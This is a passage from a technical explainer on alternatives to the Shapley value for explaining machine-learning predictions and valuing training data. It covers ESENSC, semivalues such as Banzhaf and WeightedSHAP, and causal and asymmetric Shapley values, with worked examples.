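All the attributions add up to the correct total, which is 3 in the running example and 1 in the beetle example. ESENSC gives the temperature all the credit, which happens to match the explanation people prefer. But someone checking whether the model uses a particular mutation would get the wrong answer from ESENSC.

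The result is also unstable. If one mutation by itself raised the output by 0.001, its attribution would jump from 0 to about 0.25, because it would then qualify for a share of the surplus. Hiraki and colleagues acknowledge that ESENSC is not continuous in general. They also give a four-feature game in which a feature that never lowers the output gets an attribution of −0.05, which can't happen with Shapley values.

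ESENSC has its own uniqueness theorem, for games with four or more features. It is the only rule that satisfies these five axioms:

- efficiency
- the null player axiom
- pairwise splitting: if a game has no interactions among three or more features, each feature gets its own dividend and half of each of its pair dividends
- a condition on differences: if the gap between two features' contributions is the same in two games, the gap between their attributions must be the same too, provided that both features qualify for the surplus and that the same set of features qualifies in both games
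- information parsimony: the attributions can depend on at most 2d + 2 coalition values, where d is the number of features

The Shapley value satisfies all of these axioms except information parsimony, which limits computation. The theorem therefore shows what is possible with limited computation, and doesn't count against the Shapley value where an exact calculation is practical. With three features, the limit of 8 covers every coalition, so both rules satisfy all five axioms even though they give different results for the beetle.

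Hiraki and colleagues compared ESENSC with exact interventional SHAP values on California house prices, using a neural network and an XGBoost model. They measured the distance between the attributions and the correlation between the feature rankings. ESENSC stayed close to the exact values and did better than many of the usual approximations, including KernelSHAP. The rank correlation was again close to 1 on a credit dataset with 6 to 16 features, where they added a random forest as a third model.

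These results suggest that ESENSC is a good approximation for ordinary tabular models, in which large interactions among many features may be rare. But the house-price test is less demanding than its feature counts suggest, because the dataset has only eight real features and the rest are columns of random noise that the researchers added. Those columns should have little effect on a model's predictions, so adding them tests running time better than accuracy.

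#### Proportional division

Another way to repair the solo scheme is to scale all the solo contributions by the same factor, as the proportional value did for Ann and Ben. But prediction games often mix positive and negative contributions. Hiraki and colleagues give an example in which two features contribute −3 and 2 alone and 1 together. Proportional division gives them 3 and −2, which reverses both signs. In another of their examples, two features contribute 10 and −9 alone and 15 together, and proportional division gives them 150 and −135. In their experiments, proportional rules were often far from SHAP, even after a modification that prevented sign reversals.

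### Is linearity a reasonable requirement?

Linearity is the most disputed of Shapley's axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook by Osborne and Rubinstein, who call linearity "mathematically convenient" and "not nearly so innocent as the other two", meaning symmetry and the null player axiom. The objection is that the sum of two games has no particular meaning, so there is no reason for a player's shares to add up across them.

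Kumar and colleagues describe a rule that linearity excludes but the other axioms allow. It gives null features zero and divides the total equally among the other features. For the model x1 + 3·x2 at (1, 1), with independent features that average zero, this rule gives 2 and 2, while the Shapley value gives 1 and 3. (The printed formula divides by the number of null features, which must be a slip, because the running example has none and the formula would divide by zero.)

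Kumar and colleagues accept that this makes the equal-shares rule useless for additive models, and that linearity seems necessary there. Their objection concerns models with interactions. As the previous section explained, a model that multiplies independent features, each averaging zero, gives every feature the same Shapley value, however different the features' own values are. In their view, Shapley values are then as uninformative about the effect of changing a feature as the equal-shares rule is for a linear model.

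Young's theorem makes linearity harder to reject, because efficiency, symmetry and marginality together imply the Shapley value, which is linear. A critic who rejects linearity but keeps efficiency and symmetry must therefore also reject marginality. The equal-shares rule violates marginality in a way few users would want from an explanation. When the model changes from x1 + x2 to x1 + 3·x2, the rule doubles the attribution of x1 from 1 to 2, although x1 contributes the same amount as before.

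#### Different games with the same attributions

In *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) make a different case against linearity. They judge attributions by how well they rank the players. Players join a coalition one at a time, from the highest attribution to the lowest, and the ranking's score is the sum of the coalition's values along the way, so a good ranking reaches high values early.

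A small example shows how the Shapley value can fail this test. Three players, a, b and c, play two games that differ only in the values of {a} and {b, c}:

| Coalition | a | b | c | a, b | a, c | b, c | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Game 2 | −3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | −3 | 6 |

The Shapley values are 3, 2 and 1 in both games. In game 1, the best order is a, b, c, which scores 3 + 5 + 6 = 14. In game 2, the same order scores 8, while b, a, c scores 13.

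The difference between the two games is a game in which every player's Shapley value is zero. Because Shapley values are linear, adding this game to any other three-player game leaves the attributions unchanged. Li and colleagues prove a general version for three or more players: any game can be altered so that its Shapley values stay the same but its best order falls in a different set of orders. Using a random search, they also found, almost at once, two four-player games whose Shapley rankings are each the best possible, but whose sum has the worst possible Shapley ranking.

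One nonlinear alternative that satisfies efficiency is the egalitarian least core. A coalition's excess is its value minus the combined shares of its members, and the egalitarian least core is the division that makes the largest excess as small as possible. If several divisions tie, it is the one whose shares have the smallest sum of squares. Li and colleagues prove that it also satisfies symmetry and gives null players nothing. In the running example it gives 1, 1 and 1, and in the beetle example it gives all the credit to the temperature.

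Giving up linearity doesn't stop different games from getting the same attributions, however. With ten features, any rule has to reduce 1,024 coalition values to ten attributions. The egalitarian least core also gives many different games the same attributions, since a coalition's value, if already low, can usually fall further without affecting them. Under a linear rule, a change in coalition values that leaves the attributions the same in one game does so in every game.

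#### Averages of models

Adding models together is routine in machine learning, though the sum of two games may mean little to business partners. Random forests average the predictions of their trees, and boosted models add them. Linearity lets TreeSHAP explain each tree separately and combine the results. Li and colleagues also consider this division of the calculation the clear merit of linearity.

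Without linearity, averaging the attributions of separate models can give a different answer from explaining the averaged model. Suppose a system averages the models 4·x1 and 2·x2, and the input is (1, 1), with independent features that average zero. Under the equal-shares rule, the attributions are 4 and 0 for the first model and 0 and 2 for the second, which average to 2 and 1. But the averaged model is 2·x1 + x2, and the same rule gives it attributions of 1.5 and 1.5. Both pairs sum to 3, and the rule provides no basis for choosing between them.

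The same problem would affect baselines. Merrick and Taly can explain the comparison with each reference separately and average the results because the Shapley value is linear. A nonlinear rule could give different answers for the average baseline and for the average of the comparisons.

This defence is limited because linearity applies only on the scale where the models are combined. If a system averages probabilities, the attributions for its log-odds are generally not the averages of the individual models' log-odds attributions. A user who only wants to know which features to include first may care more about Li and colleagues' ranking test than about averages.

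### Should equal contributors get equal credit?

Symmetry can reward copying. Suppose a company buys training data from a supplier, and another seller offers an exact copy. Either version is enough to train the model, so the two sellers are interchangeable and the Shapley value pays them equally. Lee, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value*, call this a copier attack and argue that all the credit should go to the original.

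Dropping symmetry still leaves a well-defined family of rules. *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1988 result by Weber about rules that satisfy efficiency, linearity and the null player axiom, and never give a negative share when adding players can't lower the value. Any such rule must average marginal contributions over the orders in which players can arrive, but some orders may be more likely than others. Any choice of probabilities preserves efficiency, because the marginal contributions add up to the same total in every order.

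The priority-aware value sets these probabilities using hard and soft priorities. Hard priorities exclude some orders, such as those in which a copy arrives before the original. The original seller then gets everything and the copier gets nothing. (Causal orderings of features, covered in a later section, exclude orders in the same way.) Soft priorities give each player a weight, and players with larger weights are more likely to arrive late.

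A feature's weight doesn't directly measure how much credit it should get, because arriving late can raise or lower its attribution. In the running example, if x3 has three times the weight of x2, it arrives after x2 in three quarters of the orders and gets 1.5, while x2 gets 0.5 and x1 still gets 1. In the OR example, the later input adds nothing, so an input with three times the weight of the other gets 1/16 and the other gets 3/16.

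The priority-aware value also has a uniqueness theorem, but several of its axioms describe the probabilities directly. For example, one requires that an eligible player's chance of taking the last open place be proportional to its weight. These axioms specify how the method should use the weights, but someone still has to supply them.

Because reliable weights are often unavailable, *Priority-Aware Shapley Value* proposes varying one player's weight and reporting how the attributions change. In the running example, as x3's weight grows relative to x2's, x3's attribution rises from 1 towards 2 and x2's falls towards 0, so the split between them depends heavily on an assumption about priority.

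*Generalized Priority-Aware Shapley Value* replaces the hard exclusions with penalties, so that priorities can vary in strength or even form a cycle. Cycles occur in human preferences between chatbots, where people may prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. On such data, changing the balance between the penalties and the individual weights substantially changed the valuations. The paper concludes that this kind of valuation is "not a one-button operation". There is usually no later task to check the result against, so the person doing the valuation has to choose the balance.

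## What changes if attributions need not add up?

The alternatives to the Shapley value described so far keep efficiency and give up another axiom. Other researchers have instead dropped efficiency and kept linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom. This changes more than the total, because efficiency also determines how much weight each coalition size gets.

### Deriving the weights from the sum

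Linearity, symmetry and the null player axiom together force every attribution into one form, a weighted sum of marginal contributions whose weights p depend only on coalition size:

φᵢ = Σ over all S without i of p(|S|) · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)].

The three axioms leave the numbers p(0), p(1), …, p(d − 1) open. To see what efficiency adds, sum the attributions of all d features and count how often a coalition T of size t appears. Its value v(T) has a plus sign whenever one of its t members joins the others, each time with weight p(t − 1). It has a minus sign whenever one of the d − t outsiders joins T, each time with weight p(t). In the total, v(T) is therefore multiplied by

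t · p(t − 1) − (d − t) · p(t).

The total has to be v(N) − v(∅) whatever the values in between, so this coefficient must be zero for every t from 1 to d − 1:

p(t) = p(t − 1) · t / (d − t).

The empty coalition appears d times with weight p(0) and a minus sign, so p(0) = 1/d. Each remaining weight follows from the one before it, which gives p(1) = 1/[d(d − 1)], p(2) = 2/[d(d − 1)(d − 2)], and in general the Shapley weights p(t) = t!·(d − t − 1)!/d!.

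A feature can join C(d − 1, t) different coalitions of size t, so the total weight of that size is C(d − 1, t) p(t). The coefficients cancel exactly when this total is the same for every size. For rules of this form, attributions therefore add up in every game exactly when all coalition sizes count equally.

### Semivalues

Without efficiency, the remaining axioms don't fix the scale of the attributions, since ten times the Shapley value also has the form above. Game theorists fix the scale with a slightly stronger null player axiom: a feature that adds the same amount c to every coalition it joins gets exactly c. The weights of the coalitions a feature can join then sum to 1. If the weights are also nonnegative, the rule is called a semivalue.

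In *Value Theory Without Efficiency*, Dubey, Neyman and Weber (1979) wanted to measure a player's prospects in a given role in a game, and considered efficiency a natural requirement only for fair division. They proved that every semivalue that works for any number of players corresponds to a probability distribution on the numbers from 0 to 1. It can be calculated by drawing a number q from the distribution, including each other feature independently with probability q, and averaging feature i's marginal contribution over many such draws.

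If every q is equally likely, the result is the Shapley value. Fixing q at 1/2 makes every coalition equally likely and gives the Banzhaf value, which John Banzhaf introduced in the 1960s to measure voting power. With q = 0, only the feature's contribution to the empty coalition counts, and with q = 1, only its contribution to the coalition of all the other features.

The model x1·x2·x3 at (1, 1, 1), with independent features that average zero, shows how far these rules can differ. Only the full coalition has a nonzero value, so each feature contributes 1 to the pair of other features and 0 to every other coalition:

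| Rule | Weight of the empty coalition | Weight of each single feature | Weight of the pair | Each attribution | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Banzhaf | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| Last contribution | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The Shapley value gives each of k interacting features 1/k of their Harsanyi dividend, while the Banzhaf value gives each of them 1/2^(k−1). The two agree for single features and pairs, so the running example f = x1 + 2·x2·x3 still has attributions of 1, 1 and 1. When three or more features interact, their Banzhaf shares add up to less than the dividend. For ten features, they add up to only about 2% of it.

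The sum can also be too large. Take the earlier model xA·xB, add a third column xC that copies xB, and use the conditional value function. The Banzhaf values are 3/4, 1/4 and 1/4, which sum to 5/4 although the total is 1. But xB and xC together get 1/2, the same as xB got before the copy was added, whereas their Shapley values sum to 1/3. This is an instance of what *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* (2021) calls 2-efficiency, the axiom that replaces efficiency for the Banzhaf value. Under this axiom, if two features merge into a single player, that player gets the sum of their values.

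### WeightedSHAP

Kwon and Zou, in *WeightedSHAP* (2022), make the main case for dropping efficiency when explaining predictions. They point out that multiplying all attributions by the same positive number leaves the order of the features unchanged, so a user who wants only the order doesn't need the attributions to add up to a particular total. They also object to the equal weighting of coalition sizes. If contributions to large coalitions are more informative than contributions to small ones, weighting all sizes equally dilutes the more informative contributions.

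The rescaling argument is correct, but it doesn't show that another semivalue would order the features better or even in the same way. For the model x1·x2·x3 + 0.3·x4 at (1, 1, 1, 1), the first three features each have a Shapley value of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4. The fourth has 0.3 under both methods, so it ranks last by Shapley value and first by Banzhaf value. Choosing between these orders requires a criterion for what makes an order good.

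Kwon and Zou's test ranks the features by the absolute size of their attributions and reveals them one at a time, starting with the largest. After each step, it measures the distance between the actual prediction and the expected prediction given the revealed features. The sum of these distances is the prediction-recovery error, and lower is better. Both the test and the attributions use the conditional value function.

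One of their two-feature models is f = 1.5·x1 + x2, where both features have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.6. At (1, −2), the prediction is −0.5 and the baseline is 0:

| | x1 | x2 |
|---|---|---|
| First contribution | 2.1 | −3.8 |
| Last contribution | 3.3 | −2.6 |
| Shapley value | 2.7 | −3.2 |
| Error after revealing only this feature | 2.6 | 3.3 |

The Shapley value ranks x2 first, but revealing x1 first leaves a smaller error. Ranking by last contribution gives the correct order. With two features it always does, because each feature's last contribution has the same size as the error that remains after revealing only the other feature. The test therefore favours the last contribution from the start. It is also debatable whether the test identifies the more important feature here, since the baseline misses the prediction by only 0.5 and revealing either feature alone makes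 the estimate worse.

#### The 100-feature simulation

With more features, the last contribution has a practical weakness, because it is hard to estimate. Kwon and Zou simulated 100 normally distributed features, each pair with a correlation of 0.6, and trained a linear model on 10,000 examples. Only 20 of the features directly affected the outcome. They then compared three methods on 100 new inputs:

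| Method | Prediction-recovery error | Estimation error |
|---|---|---|
| Last contribution | 1.49 | 9.23 |
| Shapley value | 1.65 | 6.16 |
| WeightedSHAP | 0.77 | 7.90 |

WeightedSHAP calculates a feature's average marginal contribution at each coalition size, then tries 13 ways of weighting the sizes, including using only the first contribution, using only the last, and weighting all sizes equally, which gives the Shapley value. For each input, it keeps the weighting with the lowest prediction-recovery error. In one simulation, its error was less than half that of the Shapley value, but its attributions were harder to estimate.

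However, the method chose its weights using the same measure the table reports. As Kwon and Zou note, WeightedSHAP can't do worse than the Shapley value on this measure, because the Shapley value is one of the candidates. The last contribution, which uses the same weights for every input, reduced the error only from 1.65 to 1.49. Much of the remaining improvement probably comes from choosing the best candidate separately for each input.

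WeightedSHAP also lacks the linearity of a semivalue with fixed weights, because its weights depend on the game. Two customers may also get attributions calculated with different weights, which makes the attributions hard to compare.

With the interventional value function, a linear model gives an additive game, so every semivalue returns the same attributions and they add up automatically. The differences in the table therefore come from how the conditional value function handles correlated features, and the simulation provides no reason to drop efficiency from interventional explanations of linear models.

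#### Results on real data

Kwon and Zou also tested gradient-boosted models on real datasets. They measured both the recovery error and how well the revealed features predicted the true outcome, which the method had not directly optimised. On a dataset about the noise of aircraft wings, the WeightedSHAP order reached a mean squared error of 0.53 with ten features, and the Shapley order never got that low. On a fraud dataset, the WeightedSHAP order reached an area under the ROC curve of 0.995 with 14 features, and the Shapley order always stayed below that.

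These results are better evidence than the recovery error, but the data may have favoured WeightedSHAP. According to its appendix, *WeightedSHAP* (2022) tripled the number of features by adding artificial ones that were correlated with the real ones but had no direct link to the outcome. Conditional Shapley values tend to give such features some credit. The last contribution gives them none if the model ignores them, so weightings that emphasise large coalitions have an advantage.

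The best weights also depend on the test. In the same appendix, Kwon and Zou report that no single method did well both when they added the most important features first and when they removed them first. They recommend choosing weights for the task and acknowledge that researchers haven't agreed on how to measure a good explanation.

A later comparison by Li and colleagues supports part of their case by showing that dropping efficiency can improve a ranking, though dropping linearity can too. They applied their ranking test from the previous section to tree models trained on 12 datasets. The Banzhaf value, which drops efficiency, scored higher than ten other semivalues, including the Shapley value, on eight datasets. The egalitarian least core, which keeps efficiency but drops linearity, had the highest score of all the methods on two.

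In many tree models, Shapley and Banzhaf values may rank features in nearly the same order. *Improved Feature Importance Computations for Tree Models* presents the hypothesis that both rank the features of tree ensembles in the same way, and Zhu and colleagues describe the rankings as often similar in practice. The example with x4 shows that the rankings can differ when several features interact.

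### Valuing training data

The argument against efficiency began with the problem of finding which training examples help a model and which harm it. Here the players are the training examples, and v(S) is the performance of a model trained only on the examples in S. Data Shapley applies the Shapley value to this game, giving each example a share of the full model's performance.

Kwon and Zou (2021), in *Beta Shapley*, argue that these shares don't need to add up, since a utility such as accuracy is not money and most users only want to find the worst examples. They also show that giving every training-set size equal weight can make those examples harder to find. Adding one example to a large training set hardly changes the model, so random variation can easily obscure its contribution. In their experiments, correctly and incorrectly labelled examples made clearly different contributions to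 small training sets but almost identical ones to large sets.

Beta Shapley draws the probability q from a beta distribution, whose two parameters determine which coalition sizes count most. Beta(1, 1) gives the Shapley value. Beta(16, 1) favours small coalitions, with each of the other examples present about 6% of the time on average. In the feature simulation, by contrast, large coalitions were the most informative.

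Kwon and Zou flipped 10% of the labels in 15 classification datasets and used the values to find the flipped labels. They measured success with the F1 score, which is 1 if a method flags all the wrong labels and no others. Averaged over the datasets, Beta(16, 1) scored 0.458, Data Shapley 0.411 and the last contribution 0.178. In a second test, they trained models on a quarter of the data, chosen according to the values. Average accuracy was 0.757 with Beta(16, 1) and 0.749 with Data Shapley. Data Shapley did slightly better when they removed examples from the full dataset, starting with the least valuable. That task depends more on large coalitions.

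#### Noise and the Banzhaf value

These experiments used logistic regression, but training a neural network involves randomness, so two runs on the same examples can give different accuracies. In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) looked for the semivalue whose ranking best withstands such noise. They define the safety margin as the smallest error in v that can reverse the order of two examples whose average contributions differ by at least τ at every coalition size. They measure this error as the square root of the sum of squared errors over all coalitions.

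The Banzhaf value has the largest safety margin of all semivalues. With 20 examples, the margin is τ for the last contribution, about 13τ for the Shapley value and 512τ for the Banzhaf value. Since 20 examples form about a million coalitions, 512τ corresponds to a typical error of τ/2 per coalition. The Shapley value has a smaller margin than the Banzhaf value because it gives a lot of weight to a few very small and very large coalitions, where a single error can have a much larger effect.

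The Banzhaf value is also easy to estimate. An example's Banzhaf value equals the average value of the coalitions that contain it minus the average value of those that don't, so every randomly drawn coalition helps estimate the Banzhaf values of all the examples. Wang and Jia prove that no other semivalue is a difference of two plain averages in this way.

In one experiment, 20 images were valued in five runs that differed only in the randomness of training. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.856 for the Banzhaf value but only 0.038 for the Shapley value, so the Shapley rankings were almost unrelated from one run to the next.

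A stable ranking did not always find more errors. Wang and Jia searched for flipped labels in 13 datasets, using neural networks. The Banzhaf value had a higher F1 score than Data Shapley on eight datasets, tied on one and had a lower score on four, including a fraud dataset where it scored 0.47 compared with 0.65. When they used the values to decide how often each example should appear in training, the Banzhaf value gave higher accuracy than Data Shapley on 12 datasets, mostly by small margins, and tied on the other.

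The same experiments weaken the case for Beta Shapley. Beta(16, 1), the best method for finding flipped labels in Kwon and Zou's tests, had a lower F1 score than Data Shapley on seven of the nine datasets where Wang and Jia could calculate both. The best weights seem to depend on the model and its training as well as on the task. *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable* (2025) criticizes all semivalues, including the Shapley value.

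### Amounts, shares and rescaling

Semivalues are in the units of the output, but they need not add up to the difference between the prediction and the baseline. Suppose the extra 300 in the earlier insurance premium appears only when three risk factors occur together. The Shapley value gives each factor 100. The Banzhaf value gives each one 75, which leaves 75 unexplained, and the last contribution gives each one 300, for a total of 900. If another customer's risk factors did not interact, all three methods would give amounts that add up to the extra premium. A Banzhaf value of 75 can therefore equal a quarter of one customer's extra premium even though the other two values total only half of it.

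This matters most when someone has to pay the amounts. If xA, xB and xC in the copied-column example were datasets from three sellers, a buyer would gain 1 from combining xA with either xB or xC, but would pay 1.25 if the prices were the Banzhaf values. For this reason, *Game-theoretic Network Centrality* (2018) describes the Banzhaf value as unsuitable for dividing a payoff. *Fast Algorithms for Game-Theoretic Centrality Measures* (2015) makes the same point about sharing costs with any semivalue other than the Shapley value.

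Multiplying all the values by a common factor can restore the total, but the factor depends on the game, which breaks linearity. For x1·x2·x3, multiplying the Banzhaf values by 4/3 gives 1/3 each, the same as the Shapley value. For the model x4 + x1·x2·x3, the Banzhaf values are 1 for x4 and 1/4 for each of the other features. They sum to 7/4, while the prediction exceeds the baseline by 2, so the factor is 8/7. Rescaling raises x4's value to about 1.14, although x4 adds exactly 1 to every coalition. Explaining the two terms separately and adding the results would give x4 a value of 1.

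In *Beta Shapley*, Kwon and Zou state that two semivalues with the same sum in every game are identical. The Shapley value is therefore the only semivalue whose attributions always add up to the correct total. Other semivalues can't guarantee this, whatever their weights, so any other rule that always restores the total is not a semivalue.

Like proportional division, rescaling can reverse the signs of the attributions, and it fails when they sum to zero. For x1·x2·x3 − 0.75·x4, the Banzhaf values are 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 and −0.75, which sum to zero, so no scaling factor can produce the required total of 0.25. FastSHAP instead adds an equal share of the shortfall to every feature's attribution. This avoids these failures and preserves linearity, but it gives credit to features the model ignores.

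A team that wants both a ranking tuned to its task and amounts that add up can calculate them separately in little extra time. WeightedSHAP already estimates the average contribution for every coalition size, and the plain average of those estimates is the Shapley value. On the fraud dataset, estimating the contributions took 20.7 seconds per prediction, and choosing the weights took another 0.18 seconds. The two sets of numbers may rank the features differently, so the team would have to say which set is for ranking and which is for dividing the total.

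## Can the attributions be read as causes?

Someone who asks why a model made a prediction may want to know what made the model return that number, or what causes the predicted outcome in the world. An attribution can be a correct answer to one question and a wrong answer to the other.

Martin and Haufe (2026), in *cc-Shapley*, illustrate this with a blood test for diabetes. Patients should fast before the test, but this patient has eaten breakfast. In the example, 15% of patients have diabetes, and the measured glucose is

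glucose = 85 + 0.4 · (carbohydrate intake) + 40 · (1 with diabetes, 0 without) + random noise.

Suppose the patient's glucose is 150 after a carbohydrate intake of 100 at breakfast, when the average intake is 60. With the amounts of variation that Martin and Haufe assume, the probability of diabetes given only the glucose level is 0.922. Knowing the intake as well lowers it to 0.566, because the large breakfast accounts for part of the high glucose. Knowing only the intake leaves the probability at 0.15. The conditional Shapley values are therefore 0.594 for glucose and −0.178 for carbohydrates, and they sum to 0.566 − 0.15 = 0.416.

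A model that has learned these probabilities gives a lower estimate for a larger breakfast at the same glucose level, so the negative attribution describes the model correctly. As a claim about the body, it would wrongly imply that a large breakfast protects against diabetes. Glucose is a common effect of breakfast and disease, which statisticians call a collider. Among patients with the same glucose level, those who ate more are less likely to have diabetes, even though breakfast and diabetes are unrelated in the example.

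### Setting the model's inputs

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, separate the two questions by giving each feature two versions: the true property of the person or object, and the number entered into the model. The two are normally equal, but anyone with access to the model can enter a different number without changing the person or object.

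Explaining the model's output then means asking what happens when someone sets some of the inputs. In causal inference, setting a variable is an intervention, which researchers write with Judea Pearl's do-operator. Conditioning on x1 = 1 means looking at cases where x1 happens to be 1, while do(x1 = 1) means making it 1. If x1 shares a cause with x2 and x3, observing an unusual x1 gives information about the other two. Setting x1 breaks that link and leaves x2 and x3, and any dependence between them, unchanged.

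Applied to the inputs of a model, this gives

If we intervene to set the inputs in S to their values in x, the expected output, E[output | do(inputs in S = their values in x)], is the average of f with those inputs fixed and the other inputs drawn independently of those values.

The right-hand side is the interventional value function, which explains its name. The calculation doesn't require knowing what causes what in the world, because the only causal fact it uses is that the inputs determine the output.

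Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with conditional averages, but their software used interventional averages as an easier approximation. Janzing and colleagues conclude that SHAP should have been defined with interventional averages, and they wanted other researchers to stop trying to improve the approximation.

They support the argument with experiments on linear models, where they take a feature's true attribution to be its coefficient times its distance from the mean. Interventional estimates came closer to this value than conditional ones. But for a linear model that formula is the interventional attribution, so anyone who defines the true attribution differently has no reason to be persuaded by the experiments.

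The argument is convincing on the question of what the model does with its inputs. Janzing and colleagues state in a footnote that they are explaining the system's output, "not a property of the external world". In the diabetes example, the interventional attribution to the large breakfast is also negative, because the model's estimate falls as the intake rises.

### Causal Shapley values

In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes and colleagues (2020) choose not to separate a model's inputs from the real features they represent. Suppose a model predicts bicycle rentals from the temperature and ignores the season. The season's interventional attribution is zero, although the season strongly influences the temperature. Heskes and colleagues think people want explanations to include such root causes.

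Their value function is v(S) = E[f(X) | do(X_S = x_S)], where the intervention now means setting the features in the world. Setting a feature also changes whatever that feature causes, and these changes reach the model through its other inputs. The method still explains the model's prediction, not the actual number of rentals.

A small case shows how much depends on the causal story. The model returns x2 and ignores x1. Both features average zero, their correlation is 0.8, and observing that one of them is 1 makes the expected value of the other 0.8. The input is (1, 1), so the prediction is 1, the baseline is 0, and every method divides a total of 1:

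| Method and causal story | v({x1}) | v({x2}) | Attribution of x1 | Attribution of x2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Causal, x1 causes x2 | 0.8 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Causal, x2 causes x1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Causal, common cause | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Asymmetric, x1 first | 0.8 | not used | 0.8 | 0.2 | 1 |

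If x1 is the season and x2 the temperature, setting x1 to 1 raises the expected temperature to 0.8 and the prediction with it. The season therefore contributes 0.8 when it comes first and nothing when it comes second, for an average of 0.4. If instead x1 is the temperature and x2 the season, in a model of hotel occupancy, x1 contributes nothing in either order because warming the air doesn't change the season.

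Heskes and colleagues built their causal stories to produce exactly the same distribution of features, so neither the feature data nor the sum of 1 can show which story is right.

#### Direct and indirect effects

Causal Shapley values can be split into a direct and an indirect part. The direct part is the change in the prediction when a feature takes its value and the features not yet set keep their previous distribution. The indirect part is the further change from the feature's influence on those other features.

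When x1 causes x2 in the example, x1's attribution of 0.4 is entirely indirect, because the model doesn't use x1, and x2's attribution of 0.6 is entirely direct. If the model returned x1 + x2 instead, x1 would get 1.4 (1 direct and 0.4 indirect) and x2 would still get 0.6. Interventional attributions include only direct effects.

Heskes and colleagues compared interventional and causal attributions on a model of daily bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C. The model predicted 6,117 rentals for 10 October 2012 and 6,241 for 3 December, and the temperature was about 13 degrees Celsius on both days. The interventional attributions were nearly the same for both predictions and assigned most of the credit to temperature. But 13 degrees is cool for October and warm for December, and the causal attributions reflected this by assigning credit to both season and temperature.

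#### How much causal knowledge the method needs

A full causal model is rarely available, so Heskes and colleagues ask the user only to sort the features into groups, put the groups in causal order, and state whether the features within each group share a common cause or influence one another. For the bicycle data, they put the long-term trend first, then the season, then the weather.

The causal values depend heavily on the statement about each group. When all the features form a single group, the causal values equal the interventional ones if the features share a common cause, and the conditional ones if the features influence one another. Obesity and sleep apnea could fit either description, since a genetic predisposition might cause both, or each might worsen the other. With the numbers in the table, x1 gets either 0 or 0.4, depending on which description is used.

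### Putting causes first

The attributions of 0.8 and 0.2 in the table are asymmetric Shapley values. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, keep the conditional value function but average only over orders in which known causes come before their effects. This gives up symmetry but keeps efficiency. A user can instead put effects before causes, which favours immediate causes. In the example, x2 would then get 1 and x1 0.

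This method needs only partial causal knowledge. Frye and colleagues trained a network on census data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, and placed age, sex, native country and race before the other eight features. They then divided the model's overall accuracy among the features. Sex had a fairly small ordinary Shapley value but the largest asymmetric one, about 3 percentage points of accuracy. Their explanation is that sex predicts marital status, occupation and working hours, which the model also uses.

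However, the order only decides which of two features gets credit for what they have in common. It does not test whether one causes the other. In an experiment by Frye and colleagues, a network classified one-second EEG recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time steps, by whether a seizure was under way. A seizure lasts much longer than a second, so no part of a recording is systematically more informative than another. Yet with the steps in order of time, the asymmetric values fell about a hundredfold after the first 25 steps, because the early steps came first in the order and got the credit for what they shared with later ones.

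The conditional value function creates another problem when two features have a common cause and neither comes first in the causal order. Asymmetric Shapley values then average over both orders, and in the worked example x1 gets 0.4 even though setting it would change nothing. Heskes and colleagues avoid this by using interventions, which can also be combined with a causal order.

#### Testing for discrimination

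Frye and colleagues also used an order to test for unfair treatment. They simulated college admissions in which women more often apply to the more competitive department. In one dataset, gender affects admission only through the choice of department, which they count as fair. In the other, men also receive more referrals, and referrals help an applicant but do not appear in the data. (The admission formula printed in the appendix would favour women, so it must contain a slip.)

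They trained a network on each dataset and placed department before gender. Gender's average attribution was essentially zero in the first dataset but not in the second. Its ordinary Shapley values would generally be nonzero in both.

The test detects whether gender still helps predict admission once the department is known. Whether this is unfair depends on the hidden factor. If the men had submitted better portfolios instead of getting more referrals, gender could have had the same attribution.

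#### Sensitivity to the assumed order

A wrong or unnecessary causal claim can abruptly change asymmetric Shapley values. Heskes and colleagues illustrate this with a model that returns 1 when exactly one of two independent inputs is 1. For the input (1, 0), the prediction is 1 and the baseline is 1/2. Knowing either input alone leaves the expected output at 1/2, so the ordinary Shapley values are 1/4 each. If the user declares that x1 causally precedes x2, the asymmetric values jump to 0 for x1 and 1/2 for x2, even if the causal link has zero strength. Causal Shapley values remain at 1/4 each.

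The order doesn't fully solve the problem of copied columns either. In the earlier model xA·xB, adding xC, an exact copy of xB, raised xA's conditional attribution from 1/2 to 2/3. Kumar and colleagues state that if xC is known to be an effect of xB, asymmetric values restore the original attributions. The copy does get zero, but xA still gets 2/3, because xB comes before xC in three equally weighted orders and xA contributes 1 in two of them. Its attribution returns to 1/2 only if xC must also come after xA, which the causal link between xB and xC does not imply.

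### Shapley Flow

Wang, Wiens and Lundberg (2020) object in *Shapley Flow* that these methods make a cause compete with its own effects for credit. Asymmetric values can give all the credit to the cause, while causal Shapley values divide it between the cause and its effects. Shapley Flow instead assigns credit to the arrows in a causal diagram.

Suppose again that x1 causes x2, so that x2 is 0.8·x1 plus other influences. At (1, 1), those other influences supply the remaining 0.2. Compared with a reference where everything is zero, the arrows get:

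| Arrow | Credit |
|---|---|
| x1 to x2 | 0.8 |
| other influences to x2 | 0.2 |
| x2 to the model | 1 |
| x1 directly to the model | 0 |

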